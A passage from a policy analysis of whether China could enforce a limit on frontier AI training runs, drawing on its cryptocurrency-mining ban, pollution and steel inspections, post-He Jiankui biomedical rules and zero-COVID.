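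The rewards for mining also grew as Bitcoin rose from about $32,000 during the June 2021 crackdown (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021) to about $126,000 in October 2025. Mining itself still wasn't a crime, although a miner might commit one by stealing electricity or laundering money.

It is hard to know how much Beijing minded that some mining survived. The biggest mines had closed, the pressure on coal had eased, and the leadership didn't visibly return to the subject for several years. Beijing may have stopped trying once it had most of what it wanted, so the survival of mining is weaker evidence than it seems that the government couldn't enforce the ban.

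### Would a training run be easier to stop?

A frontier training run is harder to split between sites than a cryptocurrency mine, and this favours inspectors. Mining machines work independently and the pool adds up their results, so an owner can spread them across a hundred sheds and earn the same as before. Splitting a training run makes it less efficient.

However, the size of a training run might not reveal it. If China's miners use 25 joules for every trillion guesses, a reasonable figure for fairly modern machines, they were drawing about 2.9 gigawatts in June 2026, roughly 70 times the power of a 10^26 run. The miners are spread over many more sites, but an illegal industry was still using a very large amount of electricity five years after the ban.

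A secret training run would be harder to detect from network traffic than cryptocurrency mining is. A mining machine has to stay connected to its pool, and anyone monitoring the network can recognise the connection unless the miner disguises it. In November 2021 Peking University (2021) told its departments that higher authorities had detected mining on some of its computers, most of it by viruses that had got in without the owners' knowledge. The authorities could evidently identify individual infected machines inside a large university. A training run inside one building needs no such connection, because the company can bring the data in and take the finished model out on hard drives. Foreign researchers could see mining return to China because miners have to take part in a worldwide public network, but nothing similar would alert them to a secret training run.

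Mining machines can only mine, so finding a room full of them is enough to prove a violation. Finding a room full of AI chips proves much less, because the chips have other uses. But AI chips are much harder to replace. Chinese buyers were paying about $27,000 for an H200, and at that price the 29,000 chips needed for a 10^26 run would cost nearly $800 million. Having them confiscated would hurt even a large company, and few lenders would finance the purchase if a single inspection could lead to the loss of all the chips.

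Miners were also used to moving. Before the ban, many moved their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season and back afterward. In 2020, according to Rauchs, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% over the season. When the ban came, miners could ship their machines abroad, and Kazakhstan's share of world mining rose from 8.2% in April 2021 to 18.1% in August. An AI cluster is much harder to move because of its cooling and fast internal network, though a company may be able to rent another one abroad.

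Miners could comply with the ban by leaving China. Beijing didn't need to care where they went, because a mine in Kazakhstan doesn't burn Chinese coal. A limit on AI development would fail if a Chinese laboratory moved its largest training run to Malaysia, so it would have to cover Chinese companies' work abroad, which the mining ban did not.

Ownership is the difference between cryptocurrency mining and frontier AI that most favours Beijing. Many miners were obscure and could close one company and open another in the next county. Alibaba and DeepSeek can't do that, because their founders are famous, their staff have careers to protect, and their main business depends on permission from the Cyberspace Administration of China. The state would be looking for secret AI development inside a small number of known organisations, and could question their employees.

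Almost nobody in Beijing wanted cryptocurrency mining to continue, an advantage that a limit on AI would lack. The NDRC, China's planning ministry, said in its notice that mining contributed little to the economy. It also told officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data, so that the crackdown wouldn't damage industries the ministry wanted to grow. Frontier AI is one of those industries, so an official who closed an AI cluster would be disrupting the ministry's own plans. I think this matters more than any of the technical differences, because the power cuts, surcharges and inspections that worked in 2021 all depended on officials who were willing to use them.

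An AI limit would also need a much higher rate of compliance than the mining ban. The harm from mining grows roughly in proportion to the amount of it, so closing half the mines saves about half the electricity. Beijing can tolerate a fifth, or an eighth, of the world's mining remaining in China. But an AI limit might fail because of one laboratory, even if every other company obeyed. If a single secret run produced a dangerous model, the laboratory could copy it as often as it liked.

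If five laboratories each attempted a secret run, and inspectors had an 80% chance of stopping each one independently of the others, they would stop all five only about a third of the time. To have a 90% chance of stopping all five, they would need about a 98% chance of stopping each one.

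## Local governments under central inspection: pollution and steel

Inspectors looking for a secret training run would need help from local officials, who approve the buildings, arrange the power supply and often know the managers. Some local officials hid cryptocurrency mining operations, and a leading AI laboratory could be worth more to them than those were. Beijing has spent more than ten years trying to overcome similar resistance from local governments that wanted to keep polluting factories and surplus steel mills open.

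### What a laboratory is worth to its city

A Chinese city usually protects a company for its taxes and jobs. Local governments keep half of the value-added tax from their area and 40% of the corporate income tax, and a big steel mill employs thousands of people who might protest if it closed. An AI laboratory offers much less of either, because its staff is small and it pays no tax on profits while it is losing money.

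A laboratory becomes more valuable to a local government when it needs a place to train its models. The chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would be worth nearly $800 million, so a county that hosted them could probably meet its annual investment target with that one project. Its leaders would get credit for the investment long before anyone asked what the chips were being used for.

Some cities also own shares in these companies, as Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu do in Zhipu, and a limit could reduce the value of those shares. Pride gives cities another reason to resist a limit. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, commentators in Nanjing asked why the company had come from Hangzhou instead of their own city.

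Competition between cities weakens enforcement further. If Hangzhou enforced a compute cap strictly and Chengdu didn't, some of Hangzhou's researchers and investors would probably move to Chengdu. Each city would have a reason to be slightly laxer than its rivals, even if every mayor thought the cap was sensible.

### A month with the inspectors

Beijing's main tool against the same incentives in pollution control is the central environmental inspection, which it first tried in late 2015. The new system shifted inspectors' focus from businesses to the governments that were supposed to supervise them, according to *China Concludes 1st Round of Central Government Environmental Inspections* by ChemLinked, a compliance consultancy.

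The inspectors work for a leading group under the Politburo. They can inspect provincial party committees and governments, large state companies and even the environment ministry, as an official told Xinhua (2025) when the party and State Council issued new regulations that May. Provinces run their own inspections at a lower level.

An inspection team stays in a province for about a month. Its leader usually holds ministerial rank and reports to a group under a vice-premier, so a provincial governor can't easily ignore the team. In May 2026, teams went to Guangdong, home of Huawei and Tencent, and six other regions, and each was to open a hotline and a postal box for complaints (Hou 2026, *China launches new round of central environmental inspections*).

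Officials then have to deal with the complaints quickly. One complaint on Shenzhen's public list for 16 May was that a metal-plating factory was releasing untreated waste water and fumes. Officials sampled both the next day. The samples met the standards, but fumes were escaping from a workshop with an open door, so officials rated the complaint partly true and told the factory to fix the problem. The list has a column for any official punished over a complaint.

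When the inspection team leaves, it hands its findings and the worst cases to the province, which must correct the problems and decide whom to punish. According to *New guideline bolsters green inspections* (Hou, 2025), the province's final report must cover both, and inspection results now count in officials' performance evaluations. The Inner Mongolia government, for example, assesses 103 county party secretaries on environmental protection and uses pollution-control scores in officials' annual appraisals.

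In the first round, inspectors referred 509 cases to the provinces, which held 4,218 people to account for them. The second round's first teams went out in July 2019 (Hou, 2020, *Inspection uncovers environmental woes*), and the round ended in June 2022. It led to action against 3,371 people, 336 of whom worked for state-owned companies, according to CGTN's *3,371 people held accountable for environment-related misconduct in China* (2023). The third round started in November 2023 with five provinces, where the authorities held 289 officials accountable, according to China Daily's *China holds 289 officials accountable for environmental protection problems*.

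| Round | Provinces | People held accountable in the provinces | Average per province |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2015 to 2017 | 31 | 4,218 | 136 |
| Second, 2019 to 2022 | 31 | 3,035 | 98 |
| Third, first batch only | 5 | 289 | 58 |

The average has fallen by more than half. Local governments may be breaking fewer rules, or inspectors may have become more lenient. Five provinces are also too few to say much about the third round.

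Officials who are "held accountable" may face very little punishment. About half of the 3,035 local officials in the second round received formal discipline, and the authorities summoned another 782 without giving details, according to Hou (2023), *3,400 officials held accountable for environmental violations*. But even a formal warning hurts an ambitious official, because it blocks promotion for a time. Some senior officials have lost their jobs, including the party secretary of Liaoyuan, a city in the north-east, according to China Services Info's *environmental inspections show their effectiveness*.

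Inspectors returned to 20 provinces in 2018 to check on the repairs and found that some hadn't been made. ChemLinked reports that the inspectors complained of "pretend" rectification, and that the authorities held another 8,790 people responsible. China Daily's *Local officials held accountable over environmental problems* reports that some governments had resorted to outright deception. Officials and companies had apparently assumed that the inspectors wouldn't return.

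Other local governments overreacted by ordering every business to close temporarily, including those that had broken no rules, so that inspectors would find nothing wrong. The ministry banned such shutdowns in 2019, according to the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Ecology and Environment's *China warns of blanket restrictions in new round of environmental inspection* (2019).

### Readings that officials could alter

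An inspection team that visits for a month relies on other people's measurements for the rest of the time. Until about 2013, city environmental bureaus collected readings from their own air-quality stations and sent them to the central government, which didn't validate them. China then automated the stations so that the central government received the readings in real time.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the change to estimate how much the cities had been underreporting. They compared readings just before and just after the day of automation at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation, and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no jump in pollution, and the instruments for PM10 hadn't changed,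 so the most likely explanation is that officials had been leaving out bad days or writing down lower numbers.

Greenstone and colleagues found statistically clear underreporting of pollution in 33 of the 74 cities for which they could make separate estimates. The cheating was worse in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, where accurate figures would have been most embarrassing.

Automatic instruments didn't end the problem, because factories could interfere with them. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) studied 256 coal power plants in four provinces. The plants had to meet stricter limits on sulphur dioxide from July 2014, and monitors in their chimneys recorded emissions every hour. For 35 plants with few others nearby, the paper compared these records with satellite readings of the surrounding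 area.

| Region | Old limit (mg per cubic metre) | New limit | Change on chimney monitors | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted | 400 | 200 | About −33% | About −21% |
| Most polluted | 400 | 50 | About −51% | About zero |

The satellites confirmed much of the improvement where the new limit was moderate. Where the limit was toughest, the monitors recorded the biggest improvement, but the satellites showed none. Some plants there also stopped reporting for a few weeks, then reported much better compliance when they resumed.

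Karplus and colleagues think falsification is plausible but don't claim to have proved it. Plants might instead have shifted work to boilers without monitors, which would defeat the rule's purpose but leave the records accurate. The comparison for the most polluted regions also rests on only 190 monthly observations, against 711 for the others. Still, plants had an obvious incentive to cheat, because the penalty for false data had historically been lower than for exceeding the limit. Beijing has since tightened the rules on data, and a State Council regulation in force since January 2026 covers environmental monitoring by companies as well as by the government.

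Cities kept interfering with the air-quality stations too. Officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton into them. In *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, Turiel and Kaufmann compared hourly readings from local stations and American diplomatic missions in five cities from January 2015 to June 2017. They found that the local stations systematically reported lower pollution levels than the American ones when the air was bad.

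In 2016 Beijing took control of pollution monitoring stations from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It chose and paid the firms, and assigned each one cities in several provinces so that no mayor would have much influence over any of them. The cities got round this by offering the firms other business. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the chance of a city awarding a contract to the firm that monitored it rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such a contract, reported pollution fell but satellite readings didn't, and officials took less action against polluters near the stations.

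The pattern came from cities whose leaders were 57 or younger, and so still eligible for promotion. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in cities with these contracts, collusion cancelled 65% to 130% of the improvement that outsourcing had brought. The estimate is rough and comes from a working paper, and satellites measure ground-level pollution much less precisely than stations do. But the difference between cities with younger and older leaders is hard to explain without collusion.

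Some officials made real cuts, but only where Beijing was measuring. After automation, the probability of observing industrial activity within three kilometres of a monitor fell by 10.1% relative to unmonitored areas, according to HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025). The air near the monitors also became more humid, which is consistent with accounts of water spraying.

China's air became much cleaner in these years despite the cheating. Greenstone and colleagues call the campaign "extraordinarily successful", and the satellite data they used show pollution falling. Beijing was able to reduce pollution a great deal without honest figures from every city, but far less cheating would be enough to defeat a limit on frontier AI.

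### Closing the whole district

When ordinary supervision fails, Beijing sometimes orders local officials to close factories, even ones that have broken no rules. In *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023), the political scientist Denise van der Kamp calls this "blunt force regulation". During two years of fieldwork in China's industrial regions, she found that ministries were sending local regulators lists of firms to close or shrink by a deadline. The regulators often enforced these orders by cutting off the firms' power. Firms that had invested in cleaner equipment closed along with the worst polluters.

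In *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control*, a chapter of the book, van der Kamp argues that the real targets of this approach are officials, not the polluters it appears meant to frighten. An official told to fine every factory that exceeds a limit has many chances to look away, and his superiors may never know. If he is told to close the factory instead, they can check whether it is still running.

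Van der Kamp used satellite data and records of enforcement by cities, and found that the closures did reduce pollution but did immense damage to local jobs, revenue and growth. Closures were more common in places with low revenue per person, which suggests a simpler explanation. Poor environmental bureaus may close factories because they can't afford to monitor them. Van der Kamp partly accepts this. She told Goron (2023), who interviewed her about the book, that one official also liked closures because, if every factory closes, nobody asks which inspector had been ignoring the dirty ones. But her data cover orders from higher levels of government, and she doubts that poor cities would choose such damaging measures themselves.

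Blunt-force shutdowns also make ordinary regulation harder afterwards. A factory owner who paid for filters and was closed anyway has little reason to pay for them again. An AI company that had reported its training runs honestly would likewise have little reason to keep doing so if Beijing caught one company cheating and then switched off every large cluster in the province.

### Steel mills and the wrong number

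In February 2016 the State Council set out to close 100 to 150 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity within five years, along with about 500 million tonnes of coal capacity. It promised 100 billion yuan to help workers who would lose their jobs. By its own count, the government closed more than 65 million tonnes of steel capacity and 290 million tonnes of coal that year, well over its targets, and it beat its steel target again in 2017.

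Steel output rose from about 800 million tonnes in 2015 to more than a billion in 2020, even though Beijing had told the provinces to cut capacity, the amount their mills could produce. Many provinces responded by closing furnaces that weren't producing anything. Greenpeace and the Chinese consultancy Custeel estimated that nearly three-quarters of the steel capacity closed in 2016 was already idle.

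The campaign against induction furnaces went better. Small mills used them to melt scrap into cheap, often substandard steel, much of which never appeared in official statistics. Beijing ordered all such mills to stop by the end of June 2017 and reported removing about 140 million tonnes of capacity. Making ordinary construction steel this way was illegal at any scale, so inspectors didn't have to measure anything. Local officials also knew they could be punished for protecting a mill. Six months before the deadline, the State Council publicised violations at two steel companies, one in Jiangsu and one in Hebei, and the two provinces punished more than 100 people. Legal mills took over some of the lost business, so part of the later rise in official output replaced steel that had previously gone unrecorded.

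Falsified records were still a problem in 2021. That March the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, made an unannounced visit to Tangshan, China's biggest steelmaking city, during a pollution alert that required mills to cut production. He found that four mills hadn't done so and had falsified records to hide it. The city then restricted most of its mills for the rest of the year, and in early 2022 local courts jailed nearly 50 people from four steel companies for faking emissions data. The punishments were severe, but it had taken a minister's surprise visit to catch the mills, even though Beijing already watched Tangshan more closely than almost any other city. In July 2021, *MEE proceeds with second round of environmental inspection* (Ouyang, 2021) reported that environmental inspectors would also review past years' capacity cuts.

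In July 2025 the leadership started another campaign, this time against "involution", its term for competition so fierce that companies ruin one another with price cuts. That month Xi asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

The first results were mixed. Steel output fell by about 4% in 2025, to below a billion tonnes for the first time since 2019, but a long slump in construction had reduced demand, so some of the fall would have happened without the drive. Mills exported a record amount, and Chinese factory prices were still lower in December 2025 than a year earlier. Local governments still had much the same reasons to keep their factories running.

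### Taking these methods to a laboratory

Enforcement against mills and factories worked best when officials had something definite to look for and Beijing could see the evidence without going through the city government. It also helped if inspectors returned and if officials were personally punished for failure. A limit on AI would meet some of these conditions much more easily than others.

The steel campaign shows how easily Beijing could set a target for the wrong quantity. If it ordered each province to retire a tenth of its AI chips, the provinces would presumably retire the oldest ones, and companies would keep training with the rest. A limit on the number of computing operations in a single training run would also be definite, and it would be closer to what Beijing wanted to control. But finding AI chips would be weak evidence that a company had broken it, whereas an induction furnace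 making construction steel was illegal wherever an inspector found it. Beijing could make violations easier to identify by banning unregistered clusters above a certain size. Inspectors would then only have to find the chips and check a list, although the list wouldn't show what a registered cluster was doing.

Pollution is easier to inspect than AI training because it leaves the factory. Greenstone and colleagues used satellite measurements to show that cities were lying about their air quality, and foreign scientists traced illegal emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 to China in a similar way. A training run releases nothing comparable. Beijing could require data centres to send their chips' activity logs straight to a central agency, as air-quality stations do with their readings. But with no independent measurement to check the logs against, the agency might not notice for years if they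 were false. Companies could also move training to unmonitored machines, much as some power plants may have shifted work to unmonitored boilers.

Hiring outsiders to check the logs would create the same conflict of interest that Fisman and colleagues found. Few Chinese organisations have the skills to audit a frontier training run, and most of them would like to do business with Alibaba, Tencent or the cities that host them. Beijing could forbid auditors to take any other work from the companies and cities they inspect. It doesn't seem to have done this with the air-quality firms, and Fisman and colleagues speculate that such a rule might have discouraged firms from bidding.

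Return visits would be much easier to arrange for AI. In the first round of environmental inspections, the authorities fined more than 40,000 businesses. China probably has no more than a few dozen companies that could attempt a frontier run, and most of the best known are in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The government could station inspectors permanently in every one of them, and it would have to, because environmental inspections are far too infrequent to copy. Guangdong's last full inspection before May 2026 was in 2021, and a company could complete more than a dozen 100-day training runs in that time. The data centres are more spread out than the laboratories, though, and some of the largest are in poor western regions that badly want the investment.

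The hotline wouldn't help much with AI. In the first round of inspections, the public sent in more than 212,000 complaints because people can smell a chemical plant, but only employees would know about a secret training run. Beijing could offer them rewards and protection, but in a laboratory with 200 staff, the managers could probably guess who had reported it.

Personal liability may be the strongest tool. Van der Kamp found that central pollution inspections had limited long-term effects, while anti-corruption investigations were associated with lower pollution, which suggests that local officials respond more to personal risk than to inspections. The party has kept increasing that risk. Under its liability rules for environmental damage, revised in July 2026 and published that August, the party secretary and the head of government are both accountable for life, even if they move to another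 post. Similar rules for AI would give a mayor reason to worry about a secret training run years after it had ended.

A mayor would also need some way of knowing about a secret training run. He can see a smoking chimney, but he can't tell from outside what Alibaba is doing with its chips. If Beijing threatened to end his career over a secret run anyway, his safest choice would be to close every large cluster in the city, or to make sure nobody looked too closely.

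Rank could also limit what inspectors can do. The party secretaries of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong normally sit on the Politburo, so they outrank the retired ministers and vice-ministers who lead inspection teams. The party secretary of Liaoyuan, who was removed, held a much lower rank. An inspector who found a violation at a famous laboratory in Shanghai would need support from Xi or someone close to him to do much about it.

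Cleaner air also had popular support, which helped Beijing to change what local officials wanted. In richer areas, according to van der Kamp, leading officials have begun to win promotion for environmental performance over economic growth. She told Goron that China might more realistically get reliable enforcement by persuading officials and powerful firms that a clean environment serves their interests than by creating independent courts, though such compliance tends not to last when interests change. Hangzhou's officials seem unlikely to develop a similar interest in smaller AI models unless a serious accident makes residents afraid of the large ones.

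## Controlling scientists: rules after the gene-edited babies of 2018

Small-scale research would be harder to stop with a pause than large training runs. Beijing has dealt with a similar problem in biology, where a few skilled people can do forbidden work out of sight. In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. China has since written laws and regulations to prevent a repeat of the experiment and to control medical research more widely.

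### How He got past the rules

He Jiankui organised his team in June 2016 and financed the work himself, according to the official findings in the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019). He recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman didn't, because he wanted to produce children immune to the virus. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so healthy people took the blood tests in the men's place. Two of the women became pregnant. One had twins, and the other later had one baby.

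The health ministry had prohibited this kind of experiment since 2003. But according to *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*, no law directly addressed gene edits that children would inherit, and the relevant provisions were scattered across several ministries' rules. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* points out that the affair also made the public aware of how weak the penalties were.

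The main safeguard was ethics review, which required a committee to approve research on people before it started. He Jiankui forged the approval. The form named a private hospital in Shenzhen, which denied having approved anything, and no one was responsible for checking with the hospital that the form was real. His university said he was on unpaid leave and that it had known nothing about the project. He also ran a gene-sequencing company. The doctors who implanted the embryos didn't know that they had been edited, Sixth Tone reported, citing Xinhua.

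The authorities seem to have found out when everyone else did, but then moved quickly. Guangdong province published its findings in January 2019, and the university dismissed He the same day. In December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). Two collaborators received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. All three pleaded guilty in a private trial and are barred from ever working in assisted reproduction again, according to BioNews' *Chinese scientist who created genome-edited babies jailed*.

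The court had to use Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which punishes people who practise medicine without a licence. In The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists*, a group of Chinese scholars complained that the court had explained nothing and that the reported wording of the sentence was ambiguous. This made the verdict a weaker deterrent, because a licensed fertility doctor considering the same thing couldn't tell from it whether he would go to prison.

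### Seven years of new rules

| In force | Instrument | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Human genetic resources regulation | State control over who may collect, store and export human samples |
| January 2021 | Civil Code, Article 1009 | A statutory duty not to endanger health or offend ethics in research on human genes and embryos |
| March 2021 | Amendment to the Criminal Law | A specific offence of implanting a gene-edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison |
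| April 2021 | Biosecurity Law | Riskier biotechnology research only by registered organisations, with approval or a filing |
| December 2023 | Science-ethics review measures | Ethics committees for universities, institutes and companies, with outside experts for the riskiest work |
| July 2024 | Genome-editing guidelines | Advice to researchers against edited pregnancies, without penalties of its own |
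| May 2026 | Regulation on new biomedical technologies | National oversight of experimental treatments that hospitals test themselves |

The new offence also applies to licensed doctors, which closed the gap that the Shenzhen court had worked around. The Biosecurity Law made it harder for a scientist to run a risky project as a private individual. More generally, the affair led China to write into its laws violations that had appeared only in low-level administrative rules, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Article 1009 of the Civil Code did less on its own, because it mostly requires researchers to obey other rules.

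The last item took the longest. The health commission circulated a draft in 2019, but the State Council didn't issue the final version, Order No. 818, until September 2025. Gu, Zheng and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, note that the government kept refining its drug rules in those six years while its rules on medical technologies lagged behind. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reports that some institutions profited from the delay by charging for experimental treatments, a loophole that draft implementing rules were meant to close.

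### A death in Shanghai

The delay mattered because hospitals were testing gene therapies on people in the meantime. Under China's "dual-track" system, doctors at major hospitals can try certain new therapies after a local review, without approval from the national drug regulator. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that since 2015 these trials have enrolled more than 30,000 people in cell and gene therapy alone, twice as many as the trials that the regulator oversees.

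One of them had a single patient, a six-year-old girl with a rare genetic condition that was slowing her development. Qiu Zilong, a prominent neuroscientist in Shanghai, designed a treatment to correct the mutation in her brain. Doctors at Xinhua Hospital injected it on 24 March 2025, and she died a week later.

City News Service's *Shanghai Dismisses Researchers After Probe Into Child's Death in Gene Therapy Study* summarises the detailed account that Shanghai's investigators eventually published. The hospital's ethics committee had asked the researchers for more material, didn't get it, and approved the trial anyway. Qiu's team had a safety report on monkeys showing warning signs, but failed to pass the findings promptly to the doctor in charge. The family paid 5.3 million yuan (about $800,000) towards the research and gave the researchers money and gifts worth another 1.06 million yuan,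 including 900,000 yuan to one man.

The ethics committee concluded within two days of the death that the therapy had caused it. In September 2025 a district health department fined the hospital about $3,600, less than half a percent of what the family had paid towards the research. So officials, at least at district level, knew about the case before the public did. In February 2026 Qiu's team published its animal research in *Nature* without mentioning the girl. The story came out that July through her parents and an investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch, reported in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (Borrell, 2026).

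Shanghai then took less than four months to announce penalties. In November it dismissed Qiu and a colleague and barred both from science and technology projects for five years. It demoted the doctor in charge, punished hospital officials and began inspecting similar trials. Users of DXY, a Chinese medical platform, thought the penalties too mild and asked why there were no criminal charges, according to Știrile ProTV's *Doi cercetători chinezi, concediați după moartea unei fetițe de șase ani* ("Two Chinese researchers dismissed after the death of a six-year-old girl"). Hindustan Times' *China finds ethical flaw in gene-editing trial that led to child's death* reported that two more deaths came to light during 2026, in hospital-run trials of therapies from HuidaGene and RiboX.

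Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent who studies Chinese science, told McCarthy that the Shanghai case was "much more worrying" than He Jiankui's because it involved established scientists at a leading university. Her point applies to enforcement in general. He Jiankui had to forge an ethics approval, and a regulator can stop forgeries by checking certificates. Qiu's team got a real approval, but from a committee that worked for the hospital that wanted to run the trial. Yanzhong Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations feared that the case was "the tip of the iceberg".

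The best reply to these critics is that the girl died before the new regulation took effect. Calvin Ho, a law professor at Monash University, told McCarthy that one could only speculate whether the rules would have changed the outcome, but he hoped they would have made the hospital more careful. The rules impose tougher penalties, limit trials to top-tier hospitals and require hospitals to report adverse reactions. The limit on trials probably wouldn't have excluded Xinhua Hospital, a university hospital with an acclaimed children's department. The reporting duty looks more useful, because a national regulator would have less reason than the hospital to keep a death quiet.

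BioWorld (2026) reported expectations that the rules would eliminate a "gray market" in these trials. That will be harder to judge, since clinics that sell treatments without permission don't file applications. *Statistic tells*, a study of how China regulates genetic research, found that administrative penalties fell between 2021 and 2024. The fall could mean that scientists broke fewer rules or that inspectors looked less hard.

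### What became of He Jiankui

He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and went back to gene editing. Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper relaying an interview he gave to the New York Times, reported that by January 2026 he was living at a government-backed research centre in Beijing and working on Alzheimer's disease, he said only in mice. The authorities had taken his passport. A sponsor he wouldn't name had provided his flat and a bodyguard, and he said a state-funded medical academy in Shenzhen had offered him a job.

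The state can evidently keep control of a scientist it doesn't trust. It could presumably have kept He out of laboratories, or at least stopped him giving interviews, but it hasn't. Benjamin Hurlbut, an American scholar who has known He for years, said the authorities apparently saw him as "a potential asset" at a time of rivalry with the West, according to the version of the interview published by Vesti, a Bulgarian news site. This is only Hurlbut's interpretation, but an AI researcher thinking of breaking a limit might conclude from He's career that their skills would still be valued after the punishment ended.

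### Edited babies, gene therapy and AI

The ban on edited babies seems to have held since 2018. McCarthy describes He as still the only researcher known to have edited embryos and implanted them. But the world knows about his babies mainly because he wanted fame, so a scientist who wanted the same result without the attention might have gone unnoticed. An AI researcher who found a much better training method during a pause would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

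The ban also had a lot of support that an AI limit would lack. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned He's experiment almost as soon as they heard about it, and foreign scientists did the same, which embarrassed Beijing. No big company's profits depended on editing embryos. In AI, training a stronger model earns researchers their colleagues' admiration and usually a good deal of money.

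Gene therapy is therefore a better guide to AI, because it has commercial value and Chinese researchers are racing Americans to develop it. China's share of the world's new clinical trials rose from 1% in 2009 to 32% in 2025, close to the American share of 35%. The national rules on gene therapy came late, the first fine was trivial, and serious punishment followed only after journalists had published the story. Beijing could punish Qiu as soon as it decided to, but it had let the trials multiply under light supervision for most of a decade. It would probably treat AI research the same way unless the leadership's priorities changed.

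Foreign pressure may also work better in medicine than in AI. Chinese drug developers want to sell abroad, so they need foreign regulators to trust their data. In August 2026 two American lawmakers cited the three deaths when they urged the US Food and Drug Administration to examine Chinese trial data more closely. A Chinese AI company can publish a model online without a foreign regulator's approval, and the Chinese government may dismiss foreign criticism as an attempt to hold China back.

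### Ethics committees for AI

China has extended ethics review from medicine to AI. The 2023 measures already required a second review by outside experts for three kinds of AI development. In March 2026 MIIT and nine other bodies adopted separate measures for AI, which took effect on publication in April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "trial guideline", although they set out what companies "shall" do. A pilot programme began in May in provinces that have national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

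Every university, institute or company whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up a committee to review it, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. A project leader submits a plan that covers the algorithms, the data, the funding and the risks. At least five members meet to consider the plan, and they normally have 30 days to approve it, ask for changes or refuse. They ask, among other things, whether people can control the system and use logs to trace what it did. The committee must check on the project at least once a year and can suspend it.

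On paper, the measures reach further into development than the CAC's filing does. Outside experts must review the development of models that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which would probably include a general-purpose chatbot model still in training. Companies can skip this review when another procedure, such as the CAC's, already checks for ethics. But a company that never meant to release its model would not file with the CAC, so it would seem to need the experts' review. It would also have to register the project on a national platform, which could give Beijing a partial list of what Chinese companies are building.

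In practice the measures would be a weak control on frontier training. None of their requirements depends on computing power, and applicants don't have to state how many chips a project will use. The other two items on the list are systems that merge people with machines, and highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk. A model built to speed up AI research might not fit any of the three. Even for listed projects, follow-up reviews can be six months apart, so a company could start and finish a 100-day training run between reviews.

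The measures also set no penalties of their own. They refer to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and others, which leaves it unclear what penalty a company would face for skipping a review if it had broken no other law. The rules that He Jiankui's experiment violated had much the same weakness.

The outside check would not be very independent either. Alibaba would apply for it to the authorities in its home province, Zhejiang, which could pass the work to a local "service center". These centres also review projects and give advice for clients, though a centre may not do the outside check on a project it has reviewed for a client. The initial decision stays with the company's own committee. At Xinhua Hospital, the hospital's own committee approved a trial without the safety evidence it had asked for, and a frontier model would be worth far more to Alibaba than that one-patient trial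 was to the hospital.

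## Zero-COVID and how long a costly order can be sustained

A pause on frontier AI would probably have no end date, so Beijing would have to keep enforcing it as the costs mounted. China's closest precedent is zero-COVID, its attempt to stop every outbreak of the disease, which lasted from 23 January 2020, when the authorities sealed off Wuhan, to 7 December 2022. The policy applied to 1.4 billion people, often took priority over economic growth and had Xi's personal backing, so it probably shows the most that the party-state can mobilise in peacetime.

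### How the controls worked

Fortune's *What is China's Covid Zero policy?* (2022) explains that "dynamic clearing", as officials called their approach, meant accepting that some people would catch the virus and trying to stop them passing it on. After someone tested positive, health workers traced and quarantined that person's contacts, often in a government facility. The city then tested everyone nearby, sometimes day after day, and sealed off buildings or whole districts until new cases stopped appearing.

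A phone app gave each person a coloured health code that determined whether they could enter shops, stations and offices. The rules reserved red for infected people and their close contacts, according to Sixth Tone.

The lowest tier of urban government did much of the work. Cities had divided their neighbourhoods into small groups of households, called grids, and assigned a worker to each grid. According to ChinaFile, official documents first mentioned grid management in 2007 and gave it a bigger role in policing from about 2015. The Diplomat's *China's Risky Revival of Mao-Era Grassroots Mobilization Methods* (2022) describes how residents' committees, party members and volunteers got people tested, kept them in quarantine and collected their location data.

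The layout of Chinese cities also helped, because many people live in gated compounds, where a few guards can confine thousands of residents. The Fairbank Center's *What Made China's Citywide Lockdowns Possible and How Did They Backfire?* argues that the state had limited capacity of its own and couldn't have kept the policy going without these compounds.

Beijing gave local leaders a strong personal reason to care about case numbers. In early 2020 it dismissed the party secretaries of Wuhan and of Hubei, the surrounding province, and it continued to punish officials for later outbreaks.

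### Lives saved and money spent

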